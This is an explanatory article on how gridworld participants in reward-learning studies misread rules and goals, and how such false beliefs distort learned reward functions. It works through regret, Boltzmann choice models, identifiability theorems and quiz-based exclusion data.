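# Participant misunderstanding of gridworld rules and goals in reward-learning experiments

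## What participants see in a gridworld experiment, and what they can misread

Reward learning is machine learning in which a program estimates, from human feedback, what people want an agent to do. The estimate is a reward function, a rule that assigns points to each step or event. Developers fine-tune chatbots with methods of this family, and researchers often study the methods in gridworlds, which are small worlds of square cells where an agent moves one cell at a time and gains or loses points. A computer can calculate the best possible behaviour in a gridworld exactly, and participants hired online can, in principle, learn the rules in a few minutes. But some participants mistake a hazard for a prize, or misunderstand what happens at a wall, and their answers then reflect a false belief about the world instead of the preference the researcher expected.

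Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid them five dollars each to judge the driving of a small yellow van. Participants first read that the aim was to get the best financial outcome for the van, then drove it around practice maps that each taught one or two rules. The last two practice runs used the same map as the questions that followed, a ten-by-ten grid with a red marker at the destination. Participants then answered 40 to 50 questions. Each question showed two short paths side by side, usually of three moves, and the participant pressed LEFT, RIGHT, SAME or CAN'T TELL. The session ended with a quiz on the rules.

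The rules of this delivery grid fit in a small table. The participants saw the amounts as dollars.

| On the map | What happens | Points |
|---|---|---|
| White road | The van moves onto it | −1 |
| Brick road | The van moves onto it | −2 |
| Coin | Adds to the price of the road beneath it; the coin stays | +1 |
| Roadblock | The van drives through; adds to the price of the road | −1 |
| House, or edge of the map | The van stays put and pays for the road it is standing on | −1 or −2 |
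| Sheep | The episode ends | −50 |
| Destination | The episode ends | +50 |

A coin at best cancels the cost of the road, so participants can't make money by driving over coins. Heading for the destination is the most profitable choice from every cell.

### States, rules and points

The state of this world is the van's location, and the actions are moves in the four directions. The dynamics, or transition rules, determine where each action takes the van, and in the original grid they involve no chance. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues) describes a later variant with tunnels, where a van that enters one tunnel comes out of another at random. The reward function is the right-hand column of the table. A participant can understand either the dynamics or the reward function correctly while misunderstanding the other.

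Two invented paths, scored with the table, show how the scoring works. The van is on a straight street of white road, five moves from the destination, and the street is the best-scoring route there. A roadblock sits on the last cell before the destination. The street continues behind the van, with a coin on the second cell back. The van drives three cells towards the destination on the left of the screen, and three cells the other way, over the coin, on the right.

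Each path is a trajectory segment, a short part of an agent's route. The simplest way to score a segment is by its partial return, the sum of its rewards. The left path crosses three stretches of white road at −1 each, so its partial return is −3. The right path collects −1, then 0 on the coin, then −1, for a partial return of −2. The right path therefore scores higher, even though its van drives away from its destination.

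Most people would find that odd, and regret is a measure built to avoid it. Regret is how much a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour from its starting point. Where chance plays no part, the formula is:

regret = (best total available at the start) − (partial return + best total still available at the end)

From the van's starting cell the best total is 45: three white cells, one cell with a roadblock at −2, then +50.

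| | Partial return | Best total from where it ends | Sum | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path (towards the destination) | −3 | 48 | 45 | 0 |
| Right path (away, over the coin) | −2 | 43 | 41 | 4 |

The left path wastes no points, but the right path wastes four because the van has to drive back. The definition of regret changes slightly when there are tunnels or other chance events. It then compares the expected value of each move with that of the best available move, so a poor decision still counts as poor even if it turns out well by luck.

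People do not always choose the better option, and reward-learning methods allow for that with the Boltzmann model, a model of noisy choice in which better options are chosen more often:

P(left) = e^(β × score of left) / (e^(β × score of left) + e^(β × score of right))

The score can be either partial return or negative regret. When β, the rationality coefficient, is 0, the participant is equally likely to pick either path. If the score is partial return, the right-hand path is ahead by one point, and a participant picks it 62% of the time at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1, and over 99% at β = 5. If the score is negative regret, the left-hand path is ahead by four points, and a participant picks it 98% of the time at β = 1. Doubling every point value in the table has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the points. Knox and colleagues therefore mostly left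 β out, since the size of the learned rewards serves the same purpose.

Knox and colleagues found that the regret model predicted human choices better than the partial-return model across 1,812 answers. Its average error was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for pure guessing. Neither model did much better than guessing. Both leave much of what participants did in this grid unexplained, and misunderstanding is one possible reason for part of this.

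### Other ways to give feedback

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, built four common ways to give feedback into a single gridworld, where participants helped an elf called Elfie plan a route past holes in the ground to a cookie. For a comparison, participants picked one of two routes. For a correction, they dragged points on a route already drawn. To stop the agent, they put an obstacle in its way, which kept the route up to that point and forced a new plan for the rest. (Usually, participants stop an agent by switching it off.) For a demonstration, they drew a whole route, tile by tile.

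In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed one formula for all of these kinds of feedback, treating each as a noisy choice from a set of options, with the same β as above. In a comparison, the options are the two shown on the screen. In a demonstration, they are all the routes the participant could have drawn, which the screen doesn't show. In a correction, they are the possible adjustments to a proposed route. Switching the agent off is a choice between letting it continue and having it stand still for the remaining time, so if a participant stops the van one cell short of a sheep, the inference is that continuing would have been worse than standing still.

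Some kinds of feedback reveal more about the reward than others. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, set on a grid with a rug, a comparison between two routes that both end at the goal gives evidence about the rug but not about the goal. A demonstration gives evidence about both, because the participant could have drawn a route that ended elsewhere. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares kinds of feedback more generally. With only five answers of each kind, demonstrations narrowed down the possible reward functions the most and stops the least, but with unlimited answers comparisons did best. This analysis concerns good feedback. A demonstration from someone who misunderstands the rules probably does more damage than a single bad comparison, because every move in it depends on a belief about where the next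 action leads.

### The participant has to learn the "true preference"

Nobody can observe people's actual reward functions, so researchers can't check a reward-learning method's output against them. Instead, experimenters usually teach participants a reward function, such as the price table above, and ask them to judge paths. The learning method receives the participants' answers but not the table. The experimenters then compute the best behaviour under the learned rewards and score it by the original prices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scale the score so that 0 is a van that moves at random and 1 is the best possible driving, and they count anything above 0.9 as near-optimal.

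It is still standard for researchers to choose a reward and give participants information about it. In the user study for *CRED* (2026), a method for choosing which comparisons to ask about, participants were told that a robot could cross grass but might use more energy doing so. The researchers wrote these instructions to define a ground-truth reward, then measured how closely the learned reward correlated with it (a median of 0.97 for their method on a tabletop task). *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) showed participants three example trajectories chosen under the true reward before they answered ten queries for each of two tasks. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) used a grid of coloured balls and lava, and showed participants the reward used to score the agent's performance.

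Misunderstanding is unusually important in these experiments because participants have to learn from instructions what is good and bad. Outside the laboratory, a person who dislikes running over sheep did not learn this from an instruction page. In the delivery grid, the participant learned that "sheep are bad" about fifteen minutes earlier, if at all. Someone who came away thinking that sheep are good has, for the length of the session, a different reward function from the one used for scoring. A method that recovered this person's view perfectly would get a terrible score. The score therefore reflects both the quality of the method and how well the participant was taught the rules.

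### Four things to misread

Knox and colleagues ended each session with a quiz, and the wrong answers they wrote for it are a useful guide to possible errors. These answers show which errors the researchers expected, but not how many participants made them.

The most basic error is misreading a symbol. In many video games, players collect the animals or shiny objects on the map. Two of the wrong answers on the quiz are that the goal is to collect as many sheep as possible and that the van earns a reward for collecting one. A participant who believes this will prefer paths that end in a sheep. If they value a sheep as highly as the destination, they overvalue it by 100 points. This error is the easiest of the four to spot, since hardly anyone who knows the rules would deliberately choose such a path.

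A participant can also recognise every object but be wrong about a transition rule. When the van drives into a house, it stays where it is and pays for the road. The quiz also offers the answers "The episode ends" and "You get stuck". Suppose the street from before now has houses along it, and the van drives two cells towards the destination and then turns into a house. Under the real rules, this path has a regret of 1. If the episode ended at the house, the van could no longer reach the destination, and the regret would be 48. So a participant who believes the episode ends there will strongly avoid the path, even while agreeing with the experimenter about the price of everything.

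Researchers call a participant's beliefs about the gridworld's dynamics an internal model, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Errors in internal models also matter outside the laboratory, because people who know what they want can still be wrong about how a machine or a place behaves. Shaheen and colleagues give the example of users who avoid a safe shortcut because they wrongly think it is dangerous. An agent that learns from these users may infer that they prefer longer routes.

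Participants can also misread the objective. The quiz gives full credit for "To maximize profit" and only half if the participant also ticks "To get to a specific location". The error is hard to see in the delivery grid because profit requires reaching the destination, so the two aims mostly agree. They conflict when the quickest route is not the most profitable. Suppose the van can reach the destination in five moves over four cells of brick, for a total of 42, or in seven moves over six cells of white road, for 44. A participant who thinks the job is to get there fast will take the brick. Thinking the job is to collect as many coins as possible, another wrong answer on the quiz, is a larger error, and a participant who makes it may approve of a van that shuttles between two coins forever.

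Finally, participants can misread the question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who ran experiments on the wording, used "Which path do you prefer?" as their neutral version. Two alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" On the street with the coin, the answer to the first alternative is the right-hand path, and the answer to the second is the left. The neutral wording leaves participants to decide which standard to use, so they can choose differently from the researcher without misunderstanding the grid. *RENEW* (2026), which is about learning a world's dynamics from human judgements, has a starker example, in which a simulated agent passes through a wall and reaches its goal sooner. A person judging success may prefer that path and a person judging realism would reject it, and both would be right.

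### What looks like misunderstanding but is something else

Inattention could also explain participants' errors. Knox and colleagues removed anyone who ever preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, and they interpreted that choice as "poor task understanding or inattentiveness", without distinguishing the two. This rule and the quiz together left 50 of 143 participants. The difference hardly matters for cleaning a dataset, but it matters a good deal for predicting the remaining errors. A bored participant who presses keys at random makes scattered mistakes, while one with a false belief makes the same mistake every time the situation comes up.

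Other participants know all the rules and still cannot find the best route. This is partly by design, because Knox and colleagues built the grid so that people could easily recognise bad behaviour but would struggle to work out the best behaviour from most cells. To judge regret exactly, a participant would have to plan the rest of the route from the end of both paths, on a grid of a hundred cells, some 40 or 50 times. When these participants guess wrong, the cause is difficulty with planning, which more teaching about houses and roadblocks will not fix.

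Some participants also understand the scoring but disagree with it. In the human study for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, the interface displayed each segment's total reward above the animation. In some comparisons, most of the five labellers still preferred the segment with the lower total because the other one looked clumsy or indirect. The sample was very small, but ignorance of the score cannot explain these choices. People may also disagree with a rule for judging paths. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained ten participants to judge by partial return and another ten to judge by regret, and asked each group how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret.

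A participant's preferences may also reflect beliefs about the agent's skill, and those beliefs may well be correct. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a car that can take a fast route near a cliff or a slower one away from it. The fast route is better for a driver who can handle it, but if the trained car is likely to go over the edge, a sensible labeller should prefer the slow route, even if they understand the map and rewards perfectly.

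### One answer, many causes

Suppose a participant looks at the two paths on the street and chooses the one on the right, in which the van drives away from its destination.

The participant may have taken the red marker for a warning sign, or may believe that a van cannot pass a roadblock, which is one of the wrong answers on the quiz. Under that belief, the street is a dead end and it is right to turn round and look for another way. A participant who thinks the aim is to gather coins would choose the same path. So would one who took "prefer" to mean "did better over these three moves", since −2 is better than −3.

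None of these people was careless, but a careless participant could have pressed the same key, as could one who knew the rules but wrongly guessed that a route losing fewer points began at the far end of the street. Another may dislike the idea of driving a van through a roadblock, even though it loses only one point, or may doubt that the van would get through intact. Under the Boltzmann model with regret as the score and β = 1, even a participant who misunderstands nothing will pick the right-hand path about 2% of the time.

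The learning method receives the same record in every case, consisting of two paths and a mark against the one on the right. The quiz has questions about the goal and roadblocks, so it could identify the coin collector and the participant who saw a dead end, but it has no question about what the participant took "prefer" to mean.

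## Theory: how a mistaken belief passes for a preference or for noise

A record of two paths and a key press doesn't show the participant's reasons, so researchers have to assume them. One assumption is that the participant's internal model matches the true dynamics. Shaheen and colleagues call this the matched-dynamics assumption and note that many methods rely on it without acknowledging it.

### Where the assumption enters the formula

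The Boltzmann model can cover any number of options:

P(c | R, T) = e^(β × V(c; R, T)) / sum over all options c′ of e^(β × V(c′; R, T))

Here V(c; R, T) is the average total reward of option c, given a reward function R and dynamics T. A participant with the internal model T_H chooses according to V(c; R, T_H). The learner (the program that estimates the reward) has no access to T_H and uses the true dynamics T. The matched-dynamics assumption is T_H = T.

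When the equation is false, the learner still searches for the values of R and β that make the participant's choices most likely. It can account for choices based on a false belief only by changing R, which makes the belief look like a preference, or β, which makes it look like noise.

The role of T depends on the type of feedback and how the learner scores it. If a participant compares two finished segments and the learner scores them by partial return, T drops out of the formula, because the score only adds up events already on the screen. The participant may still be using a false model to imagine what happens next, but the formula has no term for that. Regret does include T, because it includes the best total still available at the end of a segment, so the regret of driving into a house depended on what the participant thought would happen there. When participants judge or draw plans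 that nobody has carried out, as in the study with Elfie the elf, T matters at every step.

The learner's own model of the dynamics can also be wrong. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses that case and finds that the model's error adds a separate term to the error in the estimated reward, on top of the statistical error from limited data. More preference labels reduce the statistical error, but the other term shrinks only if the learner's model improves.

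### An illustration: two paths past a cliff

The paths in this example are invented, but the point values are the ones Shaheen and colleagues used to plan Elfie's routes. The near path takes five steps to the goal, and its first three tiles run along the edge of a cliff. The far path takes nine steps and stays away from the edge. Each step subtracts 1 point, and reaching the goal adds 10. A fall subtracts 100 and ends the walk.

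| | Value on firm ground | Value if each edge tile slips with probability 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Near path | +5 | about −70 |
| Far path | +1 | +1 |

On slippery ground, the chance of getting past all three edge tiles is (2/3)³, or about 30%. The near path therefore has a 30% chance of +5 and a 70% chance of losing a little over 100 points.

Suppose the ground is firm, but every participant believes that it slips, so they all take the far path. The learner is given the fact that the ground is firm and the rewards for steps and the goal, but it has to estimate w, the reward for stepping on an edge tile. On firm ground, the near path is worth 5 + 3w and the far path is worth 1. The far path is better only if w is below −4/3, so the learner infers that people dislike edge tiles by more than 4/3 points each, although nobody in the example has this dislike. An agent that acts on the estimate will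 take the nine-step path every time and lose four points on each trip. More answers from the same participants will only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong estimate.

The figure of 4/3 is a minimum. Under the Boltzmann model, a larger dislike always fits a unanimous choice better, so the estimate keeps growing unless the researcher limits it. Other maps can also raise the estimate. Participants with this belief would avoid a five-step path with a single edge tile, which they would value at about −30, and that choice implies a dislike of more than 4 points. No single penalty per tile reproduces the belief exactly, because for these participants one edge tile lowers a path's value by about 35 points and three lower it by about 75. Small maps can hardly reveal this, because they have no room for a 35-step detour.

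### When only some participants hold the belief

Now suppose a share s of the participants believes that the ground slips, the rest know that it is firm, and everyone chooses without error given what they believe. The believers take the far path and the others take the near one. If the learner has the correct rewards and fits only β to the pooled answers, the near path is 4 points ahead and the fit is:

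β = ln((1 − s) / s) / 4

The researcher could instead fix β at 1 and let the learner estimate w from the same answers. The estimate, found by solving 4 + 3w = ln((1 − s) / s), would then indicate a dislike of edge tiles.

| Share who believe the ground slips | β, with the rewards fixed | w, with β fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | −0.60 |
| 30% | 0.21 | −1.05 |
| 50% | 0 | −1.33 |

If half the participants hold the belief, β is 0, the same value as for people who press keys at random, even though every participant in the example is perfectly consistent. If more than half hold it, the formula gives a negative β, which would mean that people tend to prefer the worse option.

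The two right-hand columns describe the same data, and whether the belief looks like noise or a preference depends on which quantity the researcher held fixed. Reading it as a preference can also lead the agent to choose the wrong path on other maps. With w at −1.05, the near path is still better here, but the agent would take the detour if an edge path saved only three steps instead of four.

Comparing maps with and without edge tiles shows that the low β does not come from random choice. The belief makes no difference on maps without edge tiles, so all the participants pick the better path there and fit a very high β. People who chose at random would fit a low β on both kinds of map. Repeated questions also help distinguish the belief from random choice. At a β of 0.55, each participant has a 10% chance of picking the far path on any one map like the one in the example, so the chance of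 picking it ten times in a row is one in ten billion. In the example, a tenth of the participants pick it all ten times.

This sign distinguishes a mistaken belief from noise, but not from a preference. The data would look the same if a tenth of the participants knew the ground was firm but disliked walking beside cliffs.

### Behaviour alone does not separate goals from faulty planning

The difficulty extends well beyond cliffs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. The learner observes the policy and has to work out which reward function and planner produced it. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy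 as possible by assuming that the learner already knows the whole policy and the true dynamics, so it could learn nothing more by watching.

Even then, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that returns it whatever the reward. Someone who takes the far path may dislike edges and plan well, or may want the points and believe the ground is slippery. They may also want to lose as many points as possible but plan badly, or want nothing and walk that way out of habit.

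A learner that chooses the simplest explanation can still infer the wrong reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Any such program must contain enough information to produce the policy, and some absurd explanations need hardly anything more. One gives 1 point for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else, and adds a planner that picks the largest immediate reward. Another sets the reward to zero everywhere and uses a planner that always returns the observed policy. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the learner cannot use simplicity even to distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

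Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They point out that a realistic account has to specify the size of each bias, and that people disagree about what counts as irrational. The formal results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since a specially designed one could make any chosen explanation short.

The theorem allows implausible planners, which a researcher can rule out by assuming that participants plan fairly sensibly. This assumption helps a lot, but it doesn't resolve the cliff example, because disliking edges and fearing a slip are both sensible reasons to take the far path. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learners need "normative assumptions", assumptions about people's rewards or planning that they cannot get from observing behaviour.

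A gridworld experimenter can make a strong assumption of this kind, because the participants were taught the rewards. Economists use the same approach. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses whether choices can reveal rewards and beliefs together, and describes a study of professional tennis players. The reward there was hardly in doubt, since a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some further restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer how each player thought serve direction affected the chance of winning. The same reasoning would let a gridworld experimenter infer beliefs about slipping if the participants accepted the rewards they were taught, but it fails for someone who thinks that hitting a sheep earns a reward.

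### How much error the standard models tolerate

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters how inaccurate a model can be before the learned reward is wrong too. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies this question for inverse reinforcement learning, which is reward learning from a person's own behaviour. In its framework, the person has a true reward R* and a rule g that turns rewards into behaviour. The learner assumes the rule is f, and with unlimited data it settles on a reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*). If f and g differ, R_h may differ from R*. Skalse and Abate call f robust to g when R_h is always close enough to R*, and they use two standards of closeness.

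The weaker standard requires R_h and R* to have the same best policies. The Boltzmann model meets it for anyone who takes the best actions most often, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. The cliff example is consistent with this. While the believers are a minority, most answers favour the near path, and so does the learned reward on that map. The stricter standard requires R_h and R* to rank all policies in the same order, and under it the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β. A learner that assumes people always choose perfectly tolerates no errors under either standard.

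Reward learning is least robust to mistakes about the dynamics. Nearly all the usual models make predictions that depend only on the average reward of each action. With such a model, the learner is guaranteed to meet even the weaker standard only if it has exactly the dynamics the person has in mind. Skalse and Abate added in 2022 that nearly correct dynamics would presumably still give a nearly correct reward.

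Skalse and Abate later removed that reassurance in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where the two rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the person's dynamics and the learner's differ at all, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward function will be less than 0.5 from the true one. The same is true of an error in the discount rate, which determines how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

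For example, suppose two people believe they have a 1/3 chance of slipping off an edge tile. The first loses 1 point for staying on and 101 for falling, an average loss of 34.3 points. The second loses 34.3 points whether or not they fall. Both will always make the same choices, so an observer can't tell them apart from their behaviour, however much of it there is. But if the tile is firm, nobody falls, and the first person loses 1 point on it while the second loses 34.3.

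Skalse and Abate give an example in which the reward is completely reversed. An agent moves on a grid whose opposite edges join, so it never meets a wall. On slippery ground, an attempt to move right takes it right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. The numbers below are one way to produce the effect Skalse and Abate describe.

| Where the agent moves | First reward function | Second reward function |
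|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | +1 | +2 |
| Left | −1 | +1 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or straight down | 0 | 0 |

On slippery ground, trying to go right gains an average of 1 point under both reward functions, and trying to go left loses 1. Two people with different reward functions would therefore behave identically if both believed the ground was slippery. On firm ground, the agent always moves in the direction it tries to, so it goes right under the first reward function and left under the second.

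This is a worst-case result. One bad pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee, and the theorem doesn't establish how often such pairs occur in practice. The examples also require a learner that can assign different rewards to different outcomes of the same action. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed. Many gridworld studies restrict the rewards. Some, for instance, allow only one reward per kind of tile, and a learner with that restriction cannot represent the reversal in the table.

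### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though their first result is negative. When actions are continuous, such as turning a wheel by any angle, they can construct for any dataset a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the one the learner infers. They do this by making the demonstrator slightly too likely to choose exactly the actions that happen to be in the dataset. They regard this construction as contrived, and it is hard to think of a human misunderstanding that would work that way.

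Their positive result needs two assumptions. One is that a single reward function explains the data best. The other is strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Under these assumptions:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average gap between actual and assumed behaviour

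The constant c measures how strongly log-concave the behaviour is, and the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a person with a false internal model, Hong and colleagues show that the gap is at most the error in the person's transition probabilities multiplied by a constant:

2 × number of actions × largest reward / (1 − γ)²

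Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward that comes one step later. The formula guarantees that the error in the reward approaches zero as the false belief approaches the truth, but it gives almost no idea of how large the error is, because the constant can be very large. In the gridworlds that Hong and colleagues used, with five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a γ of 0.98, the constant is 100,000.

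The simulations are more informative about the size of the error. Hong and colleagues built three grids of eight by four cells, in which the agent moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. A distant goal was worth 3 points, a nearer waypoint was worth 1, and lava trapped the agent for the rest of the episode. The simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping, so they headed for the distant goal when the safer waypoint was the better choice. The learner knew the true 30% and had to estimate the value of the goal, so it could explain the demonstrators' confidence only by changing that value. The error in its estimate grew gradually as the false belief got worse, and small differences in behaviour never produced a sudden large error.

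Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gave the learner a series of models of human behaviour, ranging from near-perfect play to the imitation. The learner estimated the landing pad's position more accurately when the model was closer to the imitation. This is the only part of the study with human data, and again the learner estimated only one number.

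Log-concavity can fail in very simple worlds. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when a certain reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. The false beliefs they simulated still followed the pattern their theorem predicts.

### Why these results disagree

The cliff example can reproduce both conclusions. Suppose participants choose with a β of 1, which the learner knows, and believe there is a small chance of slipping when there is none. The learner again estimates only w.

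| Believed chance of slipping on each edge tile | Estimated w | Path the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Near |
| 1% | −1.06 | Near |
| 2% | −2.10 | Far |

The estimate is roughly proportional to the error in the belief, as Hong and colleagues would predict. It grows quickly because a fall is so heavily penalized, and the agent switches to the far path once the believed chance of a fall reaches about 1.3%, so small errors in the reward can still change what the agent does. If the learner had to estimate separate rewards for staying on an edge tile and for falling off it, the estimates would no longer be proportional to the error. Many pairs of rewards would then fit the participants' choices equally well, and some would be far from correct on firm ground.

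Skalse and Abate criticise the positive result. They say that its assumption of a single best reward fails in most real problems, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity normally holds. They also object to measuring error by the numerical difference between rewards, because multiplying a reward function and its opposite by a tiny number makes them almost identical numerically, but they still lead to opposite behaviour.

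These are fair objections to relying on the bound in general. But for a gridworld with only a few prices and participants whose misconceptions are mild, Hong and colleagues' work is probably the better guide, because its assumptions are closer to how researchers set up such experiments. Neither body of work is very reassuring about large misconceptions, such as the belief that each edge tile slips a third of the time or that a van can't pass a roadblock.

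### A false belief can also carry information

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that false beliefs can help a learner as well as harm it, if the learner knows what those beliefs are. A bias may make people's behavior depend on what they want in situations where rational people would behave the same way whatever they wanted.

One of their simulations used a five-by-five frozen lake with holes and two cells that paid rewards of unknown size. A move went in the intended direction 80% of the time. In some positions beside a hole, a rational agent always stepped away from the hole, whichever reward was larger. An optimistic agent, which overestimated the chance of good outcomes, took the risk and headed for the larger reward. In those positions, only the optimistic agent's choice revealed which reward was larger.

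The same thing can happen at the cliff. A participant who knows that the ground is firm takes the near path however bad a fall would be, so the choice doesn't show how bad they consider a fall. If a participant takes the far path because they believe there is a 5% chance of slipping on each edge tile, a learner that knew about this belief could infer that they count a fall as a loss of more than 21 points.

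Chan and colleagues also tested small random worlds with ten states and two actions each. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality and gave the learner the correct model of each. With enough data, seven of the eight led to better estimates of the reward than perfect rationality did, at some strength of the bias. Optimism did best, followed by a distorted view of chance, in which the simulated person treated an action's possible outcomes as almost equally likely. Chan and colleagues also proved that in some worlds rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while some irrational behaviour reveals it completely. An ordinary Boltzmann chooser can do this too, since the frequency of its mistakes shows how much each option is worth.

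The benefit depends on the learner having the right model. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat biased people as Boltzmann choosers, its estimates were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the data and kept its initial guess. The learner often did much better than this when it knew the kind of bias but not its exact strength. That is encouraging for gridworlds, where a researcher may be able to guess that some participants fear slipping without knowing how much. But the people in this study were simulated, and each had one known bias. With real participants, researchers would first have to estimate the false beliefs, which the algorithms that fit beliefs along with rewards are meant to do.

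### Options the participant did not consider

A participant may also take the far path because they never noticed the near one. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when a learner is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, and overlooks a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that people like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

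Overlooking an option changes which options are summed in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, whereas a false belief about the dynamics changes the value V of each option. Both errors can have the same effect on the learned reward. If participants draw the far path because they overlooked the near one, the learner again infers that they dislike edge tiles.

Freedman and colleagues tested the effects with simulated people who demonstrated paths across grids with lava. In one test, the people considered only paths that ended at the goal, because in everyday language a goal is where one finishes. The learner assumed that they had also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The best path they considered crossed some lava, so the learner seriously misjudged the reward and its agent did worse. People could plausibly misread instructions this way even if they understood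 how movement works in the grid.

Errors about the options did the most damage when the person's list and the learner's list each had options that the other lacked, and the best option was only on the learner's list. The average loss was about 2.1 points, with a maximum of 24.7, because the person's choice could be the worst item on the learner's list, and the learner then moved towards the opposite of the true reward. In the two situations most similar to this one, the average losses were 0.2 and roughly zero. When one list contained the whole of the other and the best option was on both, the harm averaged out to zero, though a learner tended to become overconfident if its list was too short and underconfident if it was too long.

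*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats wrong lists of options and wrong dynamics as cases of one general problem, and in gridworlds the two can overlap. A participant who believes that a van can't pass a roadblock has a false transition rule, and so also leaves every route through a roadblock out of the options they consider. The two errors can still need different remedies. Showing both paths on the screen in a comparison makes a participant unlikely to overlook one, but it does not help someone who sees the near path and expects Elfie to fall.

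## Quizzes and exclusion records: how often participants misread the task

The most detailed count of gridworld participants with false beliefs about the task comes from the delivery grid, where Knox and colleagues excluded 93 of the 143 people who completed the session (65%). They dropped anyone who scored below 4.5 out of 7 on the closing quiz, then anyone remaining who had ever preferred a path that hit a sheep to one that did not.

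| | Excluded | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the session | | 143 |
| Scored below 4.5 on the quiz | 58 | 85 |
| Preferred hitting a sheep at least once | 35 | 50 |

The participants were not obviously careless. To join, a Mechanical Turk worker had to live in the United States, have an approval rating of at least 99% and have finished at least 100 earlier tasks. Participants had also practised the rules by driving the van themselves before judging any paths.

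Each rule removed about 41% of the people it applied to. Probably more than 35 participants preferred a sheep, because that count leaves out anyone who had already failed the quiz. The combined exclusion rate of 65% doesn't measure how many people misunderstood the grid, since people could fail either rule for other reasons or pass both while still holding a false belief.

### What a score of 4.5 means

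A comprehension check is a quiz question or test choice meant to show whether a participant understands the task. Knox and colleagues' quiz had seven questions, each worth one point.

| Question | Full point | Half point |
|---|---|---|
| What is the goal? | Profit only | Profit and reaching a specific location |
| What happens at a house? | The van pays for gas and can't enter | Only one of these |
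| What happens at a sheep? | The episode ends, with a penalty | Only one of these |
| What happens at a roadblock? | The van pays a penalty | |
| Is hitting a roadblock ever a good choice? | Yes, sometimes | |
| What happens on brick? | The van pays extra for gas | |
| Is entering brick ever a good choice? | Yes, sometimes | |

The goal question is marked strictly. A participant who ticks both profit and a specific location loses half a point, even though that answer describes this map quite well.

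In other respects the quiz is lenient, because a single false belief loses a participant few points. If wrong answers score zero, someone who thinks that a sheep earns a reward but knows everything else gets 6 out of 7 and passes, even though this is the most damaging misconception possible in this grid. Someone who thinks that a van can't pass a roadblock would probably lose the points for both roadblock questions and still pass with 5.

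Another participant might get every price right but answer "No" to both questions about good choices, having never needed a roadblock or a brick road in practice. This person also ticks both profit and a location as the goal, and remembers that houses are solid but forgets to tick the gas. The total is 4, a failing score, so this participant is excluded, while the one who likes sheep stays in the dataset at this point.

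Participants can answer the other questions from memory of the rules alone, but for the two "ever a good choice" questions they have to imagine a map where the alternative is worse. The quiz has no question about whether a coin stays on the road after the van drives over it, or about how much the destination is worth.

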